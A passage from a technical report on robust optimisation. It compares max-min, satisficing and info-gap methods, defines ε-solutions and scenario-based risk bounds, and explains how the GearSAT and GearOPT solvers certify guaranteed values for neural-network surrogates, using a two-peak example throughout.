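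They compared both methods with StableOpt, Bogunovic and colleagues' search for the max-min configuration, which needs a radius. On an artificial function with displacements of 0.5, AdveRS-2 consistently met the threshold, while StableOpt repeatedly missed it when its radius was half or four times the true one. With displacements of 1.5, larger than any configuration could tolerate, every method repeatedly fell short. A search based on the intermediate guarantee with p = 2 fell short least, even compared with StableOpt given the correct radius. They also tested the methods on a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the algorithm chose an insulin dose and the announced carbohydrate content of the meal was typically wrong by the carbohydrate in about two slices of bread. StableOpt did best when its radius matched this error and worse than both satisficing methods when it did not.

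The max-min method lost most clearly when it had the wrong radius. The satisficing methods had the advantage of working towards the same threshold that determined the score. The experiments are therefore not evidence for fixing the required value t when a designer has a reliable radius but a doubtful requirement.

### Finding the largest radius with accurate trials

Kinnunen and colleagues' paper of July 2026 has the same objective but a different setting. As with the cake recipe, the developers control the inputs exactly during the search, and the inputs drift only afterwards. The developers can therefore test any point, and the useful points are those where f crosses t. To establish that x = 7 tolerates a perturbation of 0.5 at t = 7.5, an engineer needs to know that the broad peak falls to t at x = 6.5 and x = 7.5, but doesn't need to know the peak's exact height.

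Their algorithm, MRSBO, relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested point. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw about 100 functions that are consistent with the measurements so far.
2. For each function, locate several hundred points where it equals t.
3. Find the point above the threshold that is furthest from all of these. Its distance to the nearest one is the radius r* for that function.
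4. Test the point whose measurement should reveal most about the best configuration and its radius.

The last step uses the definition of ρ. If a drawn function has its best configuration at x* with radius r*, every point within r* of x* must have a value of at least t. A test there is informative when the model would otherwise have allowed lower values. On a two-variable test function, the algorithm ran most of its trials near the boundary and often did not test the area around its final answer.

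The researchers compared four methods on the Branin and Hartmann functions, two mixtures of bell-shaped peaks, and a benchmark in which a robot pushes an object towards a target. They ran each method 30 times from different starting points, with 20 trials per input variable in each run. They scored each method by its regret, the difference between the best possible radius and the true radius of the configuration it recommended.

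| Problem and threshold | MRSBO | AdveRS-2 | StableOpt | Ordinary maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin, low t | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Branin, high t | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Robot pushing, low t | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Robot pushing, high t | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Other three problems, both t | 0.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.01–0.05 |

Kinnunen and colleagues call their method, MRSBO, vastly better than the alternatives. The table supports this against StableOpt and ordinary maximisation, but AdveRS-2 finishes close behind MRSBO or slightly ahead of it, and the differences on Branin and robot pushing are about as large as the standard errors. MRSBO's advantage over AdveRS-2 is mainly speed. Both found the right configuration on the two-variable illustration, but MRSBO needed about a tenth as many trials.

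AdveRS-2 and StableOpt also had information that no real user would have. Both expect displaced trials, so the researchers displaced the trials artificially and set the maximum displacement to r*, the radius of the best configuration, which is the answer to the problem. StableOpt still did poorly, and Kinnunen and colleagues attribute its wrong answer on the illustration to its ignoring the threshold. The link between V and ρ suggests another cause. Some configuration tolerates r*, so the highest worst-case value at that radius is at least t, and any configuration that attains this maximum also tolerates r*. Given r*, an exact max-min search would therefore solve the reverse problem, as long as both problems treat the edge of the domain the same way. StableOpt's failure with the true r* must then come from how it gathers data rather than from its max-min objective.

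MRSBO has no convergence proof. It also works badly when t is close to the maximum of f. On a six-variable function with a maximum of about 3.3, ordinary maximisation was more efficient at high thresholds, because at those thresholds every acceptable configuration lies around the highest peak.

### Info-gap theory and its critics

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory applies the same calculation to unknown data. The analyst has an estimate of an unknown quantity u, a family of ever larger sets around that estimate, and a critical reward that the decision must achieve. The robustness of a decision is the size of the largest set on which its reward never falls below the critical level. This is ρ with the estimate in place of x and the reward in place of f.

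Ben-Haim (2010) presents info-gap theory as a tool for severe uncertainty, in which nobody knows how far the estimate may be from the truth. Max-min analysis needs a limit on the error, whereas info-gap needs only the critical reward. He also maintains that the two approaches are different strategies because they can lead to different decisions, even for someone who has a limit in mind. The two peaks fit his argument. Suppose an engineer expects shifts of up to 0.3 and requires a value of 7.9. The max-min choice is x = 7, which guarantees 7.7. Neither peak can guarantee 7.9 over that range, but x = 2 achieves it for shifts up to 0.21 and x = 7 only up to 0.1, so the info-gap choice is x = 2.

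x = 2 is clearly right for this engineer, because every shift that leaves x = 7 acceptable also leaves x = 2 acceptable. So x = 2 is at least as likely to meet the requirement under any distribution of shifts. Ben-Haim cites "proxy theorems" that give conditions under which greater robustness means a higher probability of success.

The decision analyst Moshe Sniedovich has objected to info-gap theory since 2006 on two grounds. One is that the theory is not new. In *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011), he proves that its robustness model is a case of maximin. The designer picks x and a radius r, and Nature then picks any x′ within r of x. The payoff is r if f(x′) ≥ t and minus infinity otherwise. The worst payoff is therefore r if the whole region is acceptable and minus infinity if any point fails, so the best radius for a given x is the largest one without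 a failure, which is ρ(x).

The proof is correct, and Ben-Haim's example does not refute it. The example shows that maximising the worst value of f and maximising ρ can select different configurations, but these are two maximin problems with different payoffs. Ben-Haim accepts that max-min can always describe an info-gap choice if one supposes that the person believed in a suitable limit on the error. He replies that real decision-makers cannot adjust their beliefs to make the answer acceptable. This is a reason to choose the payoff carefully, but it does not place info-gap theory outside Wald's framework. In a later essay, *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences* (2016), Ben-Haim calls the two strategies "opposite sides of the same coin".

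Sniedovich's other objection, which matters more in practice, applies his distinction between local and global robustness. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) identifies info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, a term he traces to work on stars in 1957 and on numerical formulas in 1962. Engineers and mathematicians have long used this radius to measure how a system copes with small disturbances around a known state, whereas info-gap theory uses it where the estimate may be a wild guess.

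Suppose an unknown quantity could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the estimate is 3. Decision A is acceptable if the true value lies between 2 and 4, and decision B if it lies between 2.1 and 10. A has a radius of 1 and B has a radius of 0.9, so maximising the radius selects A, even though A fails over four-fifths of the range. A is the better choice if the estimate is accurate to within 1, but B is better if the estimate is a guess.

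Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not local, because the family of sets has no upper limit and usually grows without bound. He adds that the analyst asks how wrong the estimate could be before the decision fails, without assuming that it is right. In the example, however, the expansion stops at 1 for A and at 0.9 for B, where each first meets a failure. Nothing beyond those distances can affect the ranking, so Sniedovich is right on this point. The proxy theorems do not help, since their conditions fail here.

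Ben-Haim's essay answers a different objection, that making a robust choice means implicitly assuming every possibility is equally likely. He shows that it does not, because infinitely many distributions would justify the same choice. If the analyst has no probabilities at all, Ben-Haim appeals to common sense, since refusing to choose would mean paralysis, and he admits that this argument is intuitive and not a proof. But choosing B would avoid paralysis too.

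The dispute spread to ecology, where Burgman and Regan defended info-gap theory on the grounds that it filled a gap in the available methods. Sniedovich (2014) replied in *Response to Burgman and Regan* that maximin and the radius of stability had filled any such gap decades earlier.

This objection does not apply to ρ when the configuration drifts. The region is then centred on the setting the designer chose, not on an estimate of the world, and implementation errors start from that setting. The objection does apply when the engineer is unsure of f itself, as with a neural network trained on few measurements, because a large radius around a peak that does not exist is useless.

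### A fixed solution and moving data

Designers can also ask how far the problem's data may change before a solution they have already chosen stops being good. The position paper *Post-Solve Robustness in Decision Engines* (Hu, 2026) considers software that plans delivery routes or power generation by solving problems with whole-number decisions. The plan x* stays fixed while the costs, demands and capacities θ move away from the values θ₀ that the software used.

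Hu defines two radii around θ₀. The feasibility radius is the largest change in the data for which the plan still satisfies all the constraints, whatever the direction of the change. The near-optimality radius also requires the plan's cost to stay within ε of the lowest cost possible under the new data. A radius is certified when a solver has proved that the plan meets the relevant requirements for every change up to that size.

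The near-optimality radius compares a design with the best value available under the perturbed data, whereas ρ compares it with a fixed threshold t. Suppose the design stays at x = 2 and a supplier's material lowers both peaks by the same amount. The narrow peak remains the higher one, so x = 2 stays optimal however large the drop, but it misses a threshold of 7.5 once the drop exceeds 2.5. The threshold is therefore the more useful standard for a customer with a fixed specification, while near-optimality is more useful for a company that must use some plan and wants to know whether replanning is worthwhile.

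Checking one number at a time can overstate the radius. With ε = 1, x = 2 remains near-optimal if the narrow peak alone drops by up to 3, since it then scores 7 against the broad peak's 8, or if the broad peak alone rises by up to 3. If the narrow peak drops and the broad peak rises by the same amount, the limit is 1.5. Hu describes an existing method that varies one parameter at a time until the plan stops being optimal, and notes that simultaneous changes in several parameters remain difficult to handle.

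The near-optimality radius is also hard to certify. A solver must rule out every better plan to confirm near-optimality for even one set of data, and the certificate has to cover all the data within the radius. Hu therefore proposes, as a research agenda, that planning software should report what it can establish within a time limit: a proven lower bound on the feasibility radius, an estimated probability of failure, the smallest change that breaks the plan, and one to three alternatives that are nearly as good. Unlike max-min optimisation, such a report does not change the plan, so an operator who finds its radius too small must use one of the alternatives or solve the problem again with the uncertainty included.

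## What an ε-solution guarantees

Solvers can rarely compute the best worst-case value of a max-min problem, y*, exactly, so they return a configuration and a proven bound on how much higher any other configuration's worst-case value could be.

### A floor and a ceiling

The definition comes from the 2022 paper by Brauße and colleagues. Take a configuration x̃ and write ỹ for its worst-case value, V(x̃). For a chosen ε > 0, x̃ is an ε-solution if

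ỹ ≤ y* < ỹ + ε.

The left inequality holds for every configuration, because y* is the highest worst-case value there is. Only the right one can fail.

An ε-solution guarantees that f is at least ỹ at every point in the stability region of x̃, and that no configuration in X has a worst-case value of ỹ + ε or more. To prove the first guarantee, a solver has to examine only that region, but to prove the second, it has to show that every configuration in X has a point in its own stability region where f is below ỹ + ε.

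The floor matters to whoever uses the design, while the ceiling helps a designer decide whether to keep searching. Each is useful without the other. A customer who needs 6.5 can rely on x = 2, whose floor is 7 at r = 0.3, without knowing that x = 7 does better. A designer who needs 8.5 and has a proof that no design can guarantee 8 knows to ask for tighter tolerances instead of searching further.

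A rough upper bound on y* is easy to find. Since y* cannot exceed the nominal maximum of 10, x = 7, whose worst-case value is at least 7.7, is an ε-solution for any ε above 2.3. Most of the work goes into lowering this bound.

In their 2024 paper on SMLP, Brauße and colleagues relax the definition slightly. Their ε-solution pairs a configuration x̃ with a reported value z̃, which must be a proven lower bound on the objective, and y* must lie in [z̃, z̃ + ε). They state this for ordinary maximisation and extend it to the max-min problem, where the bound must hold throughout the region and for every legal input. For example, x = 7 with a reported value of 7.5 qualifies for ε = 0.5, because f never drops below 7.5 within 0.3 of 7, and y* = 7.7 lies between 7.5 and 8. The reported value may understate the true worst value, as it does here by 0.2. Any configuration that passes this test also passes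 the 2022 one, since V(x̃) ≥ z̃ > y* − ε.

The relaxed version more accurately describes what the solver in the 2022 paper returns. The solver checks whether f stays at or above a trial value throughout a region and reports the highest trial value that passed, without computing the minimum itself.

In both papers, ε applies only to the objective, and the constraints must hold exactly at every point of the region. An ε-solution to the spring problem can be heavier than the lightest robust spring by less than ε, but it must still deflect far enough under every permitted combination of errors.

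### Which configurations qualify

With r = 0.3, a configuration x in the two-peak example is an ε-solution if its worst-case value V(x) is above 7.7 − ε. V(x) is 7.7 − |x − 7| near the top of the broad peak and 7 − 10|x − 2| near the top of the narrow one.

For ε = 0.5, the worst-case value V must be above 7.2. Every configuration between 6.5 and 7.5 qualifies, including x = 7.1, where V = 7.6. The narrow peak does not qualify because it reaches only 7. For ε = 1, the threshold drops to 6.7, so everything between 6 and 8 on the broad peak and between 1.97 and 2.03 on the narrow peak qualifies. A solver could then correctly return either x = 1.98 or x = 7.9, which are about 6 units apart.

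The tolerance ε limits the loss in value but not the distance to the best configuration. At r = 2/9, where the two peaks tie, both are ε-solutions however small ε is. Two runs of a solver can therefore return very different settings without either having failed.

If a loss of up to 1 in the guaranteed value is acceptable, x = 2 is as admissible as x = 7 and has a higher nominal value and a higher average under uniform shifts. The tie-breaking rules for equally good worst cases then apply to near-ties as well. But most solvers stop at the first solution they can prove is an ε-solution, so the designer has to specify the tie-breaking rule explicitly.

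A configuration can be nominally optimal and still not be an ε-solution. At x = 2 the nominal loss is zero, but the worst-case value is 0.7 below y*. If the sides of the narrow peak were ten times as steep, f(2) would still be 10, but V(2) would fall to 2.7, and x = 2 would be an ε-solution only for ε above 5. Bogunovic and colleagues show a search in which a standard Bayesian method had settled, after 20 measurements, on a point that nearly maximised the test function, although a broader, lower peak had a better worst case within the perturbation radius of 0.06.

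### Regret, ratios and slack that grows with distance

Bogunovic and colleagues measure accuracy by regret, which is y* − V(x) in the notation used here. Their ε is the radius, so an "ε-regret of at most η" means that the worst-case value over radius r is within η of the best possible. This is the condition for an ε-solution with ε = η, except that it allows equality. But their guarantee holds with a chosen probability, because the search uses only noisy measurements, and it assumes that f is as smooth as their statistical model requires.

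Low regret by itself also doesn't give the designer a value to rely on, because both y* and V(x) are unknown. Their method recommends the tried configuration whose region has the highest lower confidence bound. That bound can serve as the reported value z̃, and it is a true lower bound on V(x) with the stated probability.

Computer scientists often prefer ratios to additive errors. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) looks for a decision whose worst loss, over a finite list of loss functions, is at most α times the lowest achievable worst loss. For an objective to be maximised, this becomes V(x) ≥ y*/α. The paper notes that its results carry over to additive errors. *Approximation Algorithms for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (2021) derives both ratio and additive guarantees for an algorithm that prepares several solutions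 in advance. Both guarantees shrink in the same way, up to a constant, as the number of solutions grows.

For an engineer, the choice between a ratio and an additive ε matters more, because a ratio depends on where the zero of f is set. At x = 2 the worst-case value is 91% of y*. If we add 100 to every value of f, the ratio rises to 99.4%, although the design is the same. A ratio also doesn't work when y* is negative. The polynomial from Bertsimas and colleagues' work has a best worst-case value of −4.33, and 90% of that is −3.9, which no configuration can guarantee. An additive ε is unaffected by such shifts, but its value depends on the unit of measurement.

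Robust convex programming also uses ε-solutions, for problems that minimise a known convex function c(x) under constraints with uncertain data. *On Approximate Solutions for Robust Convex optimization Problems* (Lee and Lee, 2016) calls x̄ an approximate solution if it satisfies the constraints for all possible data and no other such configuration has a value of c lower by more than ε. The max-min problem fits this form if the designer chooses x and a number t together to maximise t, subject to f(x + u) ≥ t for every shift u. For an ε-solution (x, t), t is then a lower bound on f(x + u) for every u, and y* ≤ t + ε. These are the same two bounds as SMLP's, with equality allowed.

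Lee and Lee's optimality theorem shows what a short proof of the ceiling looks like. Write the constraints as gᵢ(x, vᵢ) ≤ 0, where vᵢ is the uncertain data. Under a technical condition, x̄ is an approximate solution exactly when there are particular data values v̄ᵢ and weights λᵢ ≥ 0 such that, for every x,

c(x) + Σ λᵢ gᵢ(x, v̄ᵢ) ≥ c(x̄) − ε.

If x satisfies all the constraints, the added terms are zero or negative, so c(x) is at least c(x̄) − ε. A few weights are therefore enough to prove this bound for every feasible configuration.

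For the two peaks, the opponent's coin toss between shifts of −0.3 and +0.3 provides such weights, a half for each shift. They imply that no x can guarantee more than 7.7. Since x = 7.1 guarantees at least 7.6, it is an ε-solution for any ε above 0.1. The two-peak function is not concave, so the theorem does not ensure that suitable weights exist, but the proof is valid once they are found.

Some definitions let the slack grow with distance. Jiao and Kim, in *Optimality conditions for quasi (ε, α)-solutions in convex optimization problems*, trace this idea to a 1982 paper by P. Loridan, who took it from Ivar Ekeland's variational principle. In max-min terms, x̃ is a quasi α-solution if V(x̃) ≥ V(x) − α‖x − x̃‖ for every x. Jiao and Kim study a combined version that adds a fixed ε to the slack. The quasi condition can reverse the ranking:

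| Slack needed at r = 0.3 | x = 7.1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive gap, y* − V(x) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Ratio, y*/V(x) | 1.013 | 1.1 |
| Slope α of a quasi α-solution | 1 | 0.14 |

At x = 7.1 a slightly better configuration is very close, so the slack is almost zero unless α is large. From x = 2 the better peak is 5 units away, so a small α is enough to cover the whole gap of 0.7. Allowing more slack for more distant configurations suits a factory that already runs at x = 2 and pays for every unit of change. For a design that has not been built, the additive gap is more relevant.

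### Accuracy as a probability

The scenario approach measures accuracy by how often a guarantee fails. The designer draws N perturbations at random and chooses the configuration whose worst value over those N is highest. The risk of that configuration is the probability that a new random perturbation takes f below that worst value. Papers on the method write ε for the acceptable risk, but this report uses v because ε already stands for a gap in value.

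Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, give the standard sample size for convex problems with n decision variables:

N ≥ (2/v)(ln(1/β) + n).

With this many independent samples, the risk is at most v except with probability β, the chance of having drawn an unrepresentative sample. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) gives 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ as typical values of β. A problem with one setting has n = 2, because the guaranteed value t also counts as a variable. For v = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives 3,164 samples. Lowering β to 10⁻¹² raises this only to 5,927, but halving v doubles it. The formula simplifies a binomial sum condition, which Zieglmeier and colleagues also give. For v = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, about 1,660 samples satisfy that condition.

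The result holds for any distribution of perturbations, even one the designer does not know, but the samples must come from the distribution the system will face in use. Zieglmeier and colleagues, for example, sample from the prediction errors their controller has made in operation.

For a single fixed design, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on convexity or on the number of settings. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) shows that ln(1/β)/ln(1/(1 − v)) random samples are enough to conclude, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a share v of the region is worse than the worst sample. For v = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, that is 1,375 samples.

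Searching over many designs is harder if the problem is not convex, as with the two peaks. In *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) explain that in general no sample size chosen in advance is certain to be large enough. The designer has to solve the problem first and then count how many of the samples are needed to reproduce the solution, a number called its complexity. The fewer samples needed, the smaller the upper bound on the risk. Garatti, in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, shows that assessing the risk after solving does not require convexity. Finding the complexity can mean deleting samples one at a time and solving again, although Gallo and colleagues avoid this for problems where the uncertainty is added to the constraints.

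In the two-peak example with 1,000 uniform shifts of up to 0.3, the largest shift in each direction determines the solution near x = 7, so the complexity is 2. The formula that Wooding and colleagues use then bounds the risk at about 2.2% for β = 10⁻⁶. If the complexity were 10, the bound would be 3.8%.

A small risk does not guarantee a minimum value. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates this with constraints that are tangent lines to a circle, where a solution can satisfy all five sampled lines and still violate 20% of the possible ones. Or suppose that x = 7 has a resonance 0.0006 wide in its region, where f drops to 0. A uniformly random shift has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it, so a test of 1,375 shifts misses it about a quarter of the time. The designer would then correctly report a value of about 7.7 with a risk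 below 1%, even though the actual worst-case value is 0.

Sampling only some of the perturbations can raise the worst-case value but never lower it, so the sampled optimum is at or above y*, whereas the ε-solution's value ỹ is at or below it.

*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) shows how to convert a risk into a bound on the error in the value. The result requires a limit on how fast f changes with the perturbation and a minimum probability for every small ball of perturbations. Narrow dips must then be shallow, so a set of bad perturbations with a small total probability cannot be much worse than its surroundings. For example, if f is concave with a steepness of at most 10 and shifts are uniform up to 0.3, a risk of v limits the error to 6v. An error of at most 0.05 therefore requires v = 0.0083, or 3,796 samples. Subtracting 0.05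 from the sampled optimum then gives a lower bound on the worst-case value, again except with probability β.

The sample size needed for this conversion grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities. If two settings shift independently, with the same steepness in the Chebyshev norm, it rises to about 480,000, and with three it is about 62 million. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022) derives bounds on the value by sensitivity analysis instead, but only for convex problems. Intel's problems have 5 to 20 settings and inputs, so random sampling can give a probability of failure for them but hardly a floor on the value.

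### How small ε should be

Since ε is in the units of f, a designer can start from the smallest difference that would change the decision. In the example, searching one region gives V = 7 at the nominal optimum, x = 2. Moving to the broad peak lowers the nominal value by 2 points, and the designer might accept that only if the guarantee rises by at least 0.5. A floor of 7.6 at x = 7.1 is then enough to justify the move, even if the ceiling is still 8.6. If the ceiling had fallen to 7.5 first, the designer could have stopped and kept x = 2. Choosing an ε above 0.7 without this comparison is risky, because the solver may return the nominal optimum that the robust search was meant to improve on.

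An ε-solution can also miss a fixed requirement. If the customer needs 7.5, an ε of 0.5 permits an answer with a worst-case value of 7.3, even though x = 7 would have met the requirement. It is better to have the solver check directly whether any configuration can guarantee 7.5.

It also does not help to solve the problem more precisely than the radius is known, because an error of 0.05 in the radius changes y* by 0.05 at r = 0.3 and by 0.5 when r is below 2/9.

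The model's error also limits what an ε-solution guarantees about the real device. If the real f differs from the model by at most e at every point, the real floor is at least ỹ − e and the real ceiling is at most ỹ + ε + e, so the real gap is at most ε + 2e. With ε = 0.05 and e = 0.1, this bound is 0.25, and making ε ten times smaller only lowers it to 0.205. Reducing ε far below e therefore tightens the guarantee for the neural network but adds almost no information about the device.

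The floor requires the model to be accurate only inside the region of x̃, where Brauße and colleagues take new measurements before retraining. The ceiling requires it to be accurate everywhere, because the device may have a good peak that the model lacks. Measuring around the recommended configuration can therefore confirm that it is good, but not that it is nearly the best.

Solving time often determines which ε is practical. The 2022 solver narrows the range for y* by bisection, so a tenfold smaller ε adds only three or four steps, but a single step can take hours. With ε = 0.05, Brauße and colleagues ran four versions of their solver on six Intel problems. Within two days, 5 of the 24 runs finished. The fastest of these took under 7 minutes and the slowest took 2 hours and 19 minutes. The version that used Bayesian optimisation throughout finished three of the six problems.

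Most of the other runs still produced something useful. On one problem, two versions had proved a lower bound of 1.00 when time ran out, but had not brought the upper bound to within 0.05 of it. An engineer could build the corresponding configuration and rely on the lower bound, as far as the model is accurate. In a search based on noisy measurements, the number of measurements grows at least as fast as 1/η², where η is the accepted regret, so halving η takes about four times as many.

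## Proving an ε-solution when the objective is a known formula

Testing points one at a time cannot prove either bound of an ε-solution, because a bad point or a better configuration may lie between the tested ones. But if f is a formula, a computer can analyse a whole region at once. A trained neural network is such a formula, because its weights are fixed and its output follows from its inputs through additions, multiplications and simple functions such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns s if s is positive and 0 otherwise.

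### Is a value T achievable?

Brauße and colleagues do not compute y* directly. They pick a trial value T and ask whether any configuration can guarantee it:

∃x ∀x′ ( θ(x, x′) → f(x′) ≥ T ),

where x and x′ range over X. If the answer is yes, y* is at least T. If it is no, y* is below T.

Programs called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers can decide many formulas of this type. Given constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not", an SMT solver either finds values of the variables that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. It picks one side of each "or" and checks whether the resulting inequalities have a common solution. If they contradict each other, it records the contradiction and skips every other choice that would repeat it. A ReLU can be written as an "or" of two cases, since either s ≥ 0 and the output is s, or s < 0 and the output is 0. The networks in the first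 Intel experiments had 21 ReLUs, which gives up to 2²¹ (about 2 million) combinations of cases, and a solver can rule out most of them without checking each one.

The formula for T contains both "there is" and "for all". The "for all" makes it difficult, because SMT solvers work best when every variable comes with "there is". Brauße and colleagues report that Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers, could not solve the Intel problems in this form.

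The difficulty disappears for a fixed x, because f(x′) ≥ T for all x′ near x exactly when no x′ near x has f(x′) < T. The remaining problem is to avoid checking this for infinitely many x.

### GearSAT: candidates and counterexamples

Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin introduced a procedure for this, GearSAT, in the *Proceedings of the 20th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, edited by Ivrii and Strichman (2020). For a given T it repeats three steps:

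1. Find a candidate c, a configuration with f(c) ≥ T that no earlier round has excluded. If there is none, answer "no".
2. Look for a counterexample d, a point in the region of c with f(d) < T. If there is none, answer "yes" and return c.
3. Exclude every x whose region contains d, and go back to step 1.

Here is a possible run on the two-peak function with T = 7.5 and r = 0.3. The solver proposes x = 2, where f is 10, and finds the counterexample 2.3, where f is 7. Every x from 2 to 2.6 has 2.3 in its region, so all of these are excluded. The solver then proposes 7.4, where f is 7.6, and finds 7.7, where f is 7.3. This excludes everything from 7.4 to 8. The next candidate is 7.1, which has no counterexample because f is at least 7.6 everywhere from 6.8 to 7.4, so the answer is yes.

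At T = 8.75, only the points from 1.875 to 2.125 score high enough to be candidates. Suppose the solver proposes x = 2 and finds the counterexample 2.15, where f is 8.5. This excludes everything from 1.85 to 2.45, which leaves no candidates, so no configuration in X can guarantee 8.75.

A "yes" is correct because the solver has checked the whole region of c. A "no" is correct because every x in X fails. If f(x) is below T, x fails because it lies in its own region. Otherwise, a counterexample has excluded x, and that counterexample is a point in the region of x where f is below T. The first case is why Brauße and colleagues require θ to be reflexive, and they need no other property of θ for the argument.

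The third step makes the method practical, because a more basic procedure in the 2020 paper excludes only the failed candidate, so its neighbours must be refuted one by one. The pattern of proposing and refuting candidates comes from program synthesis. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) point out in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* that it is guaranteed to finish when the number of possible solutions is finite, but not over the real numbers.

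### GearOPT: searching over T

GearOPT runs this procedure for a series of values of T. It keeps a lower bound l, the highest T with the answer yes, and an upper bound u, the lowest T with the answer no. Each round tests the midpoint, and the search stops when u < l + ε. If the user's starting values are not bounds, the program first moves them outwards, doubling the distance between them each time.

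For the two-peak function with ε = 0.5 and starting bounds 0 and 10, the search goes as follows:

| T | Answer | l | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | 5 | 10 |
| 7.5 | yes | 7.5 | 10 |
| 8.75 | no | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| 8.125 | no | 7.5 | 8.125 |
| 7.8125 | no | 7.5 | 7.8125 |

The search then stops and returns ỹ = 7.5, because 7.8125 is below 7.5 + 0.5. The true optimum, y* = 7.7, lies between 7.5 and 8, as the definition of an ε-solution requires.

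Later rounds can reuse exclusions from earlier ones. If T rises after a successful round, every exclusion remains valid. For example, a point where f is below 5 is also a counterexample at T = 7.5. If T falls, the program has to check whether f is still below T at each counterexample, so the 2022 version stores the value of f with each one.

The pseudocode that Brauße and colleagues printed in 2022 has a flaw in its last line. Whenever the answer is yes, the program stores the successful candidate with the value of f at that point, not the value guaranteed around it. At the end it returns every stored candidate whose value is at least l. In the example, x = 2 can pass the test at T = 5, since f never falls below 7 in its region, and the program stores it with the value 10. Since 10 is above 7.5, the last line would return x = 2 with a guarantee of 7.5, although its worst-case value is 7.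 An implementation should therefore keep only the candidate that passed at the final T. *Bayesian Optimisation with Formal Guarantees* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, also requires a point x with f(x′) ≥ T throughout its region, where y* is less than T + ε.

The printed version makes a second slip by applying the exclusions to counterexamples as well as to candidates, so it overlooks a bad point that lies close to an earlier one. Suppose that T = 7.5 and the counterexample 6.3 has excluded the configurations from 6 to 6.6. If the solver then proposes 6.65, the only bad points in its region are those from 6.35 to 6.5, all of which are excluded. The candidate would pass, although f falls to 7.35 nearby. The 2020 version searches the whole region, as does the procedure that the 2022 paper describes in words, so this looks like a misprint.

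### Why the search needs a tolerance δ

GearSAT as described so far may never finish. With T = 7.5 again, suppose the counterexample 2.3 has excluded the configurations from 2 to 2.6. The solver could next propose 1.9 and find the counterexample 1.6, which excludes everything from 1.3 to 1.9. It could then propose 1.95 and find 1.65, then 1.975 and 1.675, and so on. Each candidate halves the distance to 2, but no exclusion ever reaches 2 from the left, so the solver can continue this way forever without trying the broad peak.

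For the candidate 1.95, the point 1.72 would have been a better counterexample and would have ended this at once. It is also bad, since f is 7.2 there, and it excludes everything from 1.42 to 2.02. The lowest point in a region is not always the most useful counterexample, because what GearSAT excludes depends only on the counterexample's location. A bad point close to the candidate excludes more of its neighbours than a worse point at the edge of the candidate's region.

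A solver may return poor counterexamples, so Brauße and colleagues choose a small δ > 0 and exclude every x within r + δ of each counterexample, not just within r. With δ = 0.05, the counterexample 2.3 excludes the configurations from 1.95 to 2.65, and 1.6 excludes those from 1.25 to 1.95. This leaves no candidates on the narrow peak, so the solver has to move to the broad one.

This guarantees that the search ends. A new candidate is more than r + δ away from every earlier counterexample, and each counterexample is within r of the candidate it refuted. The new candidate is therefore more than δ away from every earlier candidate, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart. On the interval from 0 to 10 with δ = 0.05, there can be at most 200 candidates for each T. With five such settings and the Chebyshev norm, the limit is 200⁵, or 320 billion, so this bound does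 not guarantee that the search ends quickly.

In return, a "no" becomes slightly less reliable. Suppose T = 7.68 and δ = 0.05. The configuration x = 7 guarantees 7.7, so the right answer is "yes". But the solver may first propose 7.3 and find the counterexample 7.33, where f is 7.67. This excludes everything from 6.98 to 7.68, including x = 7. It may then propose 6.7 and find the counterexample 6.67, which excludes everything from 6.32 to 7.02. Two more counterexamples can exclude the rest of the narrow peak, and the solver then wrongly answers "no".

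A "no" proves that no configuration can guarantee T over the larger radius r + δ. At a radius of 0.35, the best worst-case value is 7.65. GearSAT therefore always answers yes for T up to 7.65, always answers no above 7.7, and can answer either way in between.

The ε guarantee changes accordingly. The lower bound ỹ is still exact, because a "yes" involves no tolerance. The upper bound, y* < ỹ + ε, holds for the radius r + δ. If X is convex and f has Lipschitz constant L, widening the radius by δ lowers the best worst-case value by at most L·δ, so for the original radius

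ỹ ≤ y* < ỹ + ε + L·δ.

In the example with ε = 0.5, the tolerance has no effect, since all three "no" answers came at values above 7.7. It matters when ε is small. With ε = 0.02, a run could stop with a lower bound of 7.64 and an upper bound of 7.655, although y* is 7.7. The formula bounds the excess at 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, but the actual excess is at most 0.05, because f falls by only 1 per unit around the best configuration. A designer who knows the radius only to within 0.01 loses little by choosing a δ of 0.01 or less, since the uncertainty about r already affects y* as much. The SMLP manual by Brauße and colleagues uses ε = 0.05 and a relative δ of 0.01 in its introductory example.

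Kong and colleagues also use a tolerance called δ, but their error is in the "yes" answer. Their procedure covers formulas with exponentials, sines and other functions that a computer can approximate. When it checks whether f(x + u) ≥ T for every shift u in a fixed range, a "no" is exact, while a "yes" guarantees only that f(x + u) ≥ T − δ. The designer therefore subtracts δ from the reported value, which widens the gap by δ in the units of f, however steep f is.

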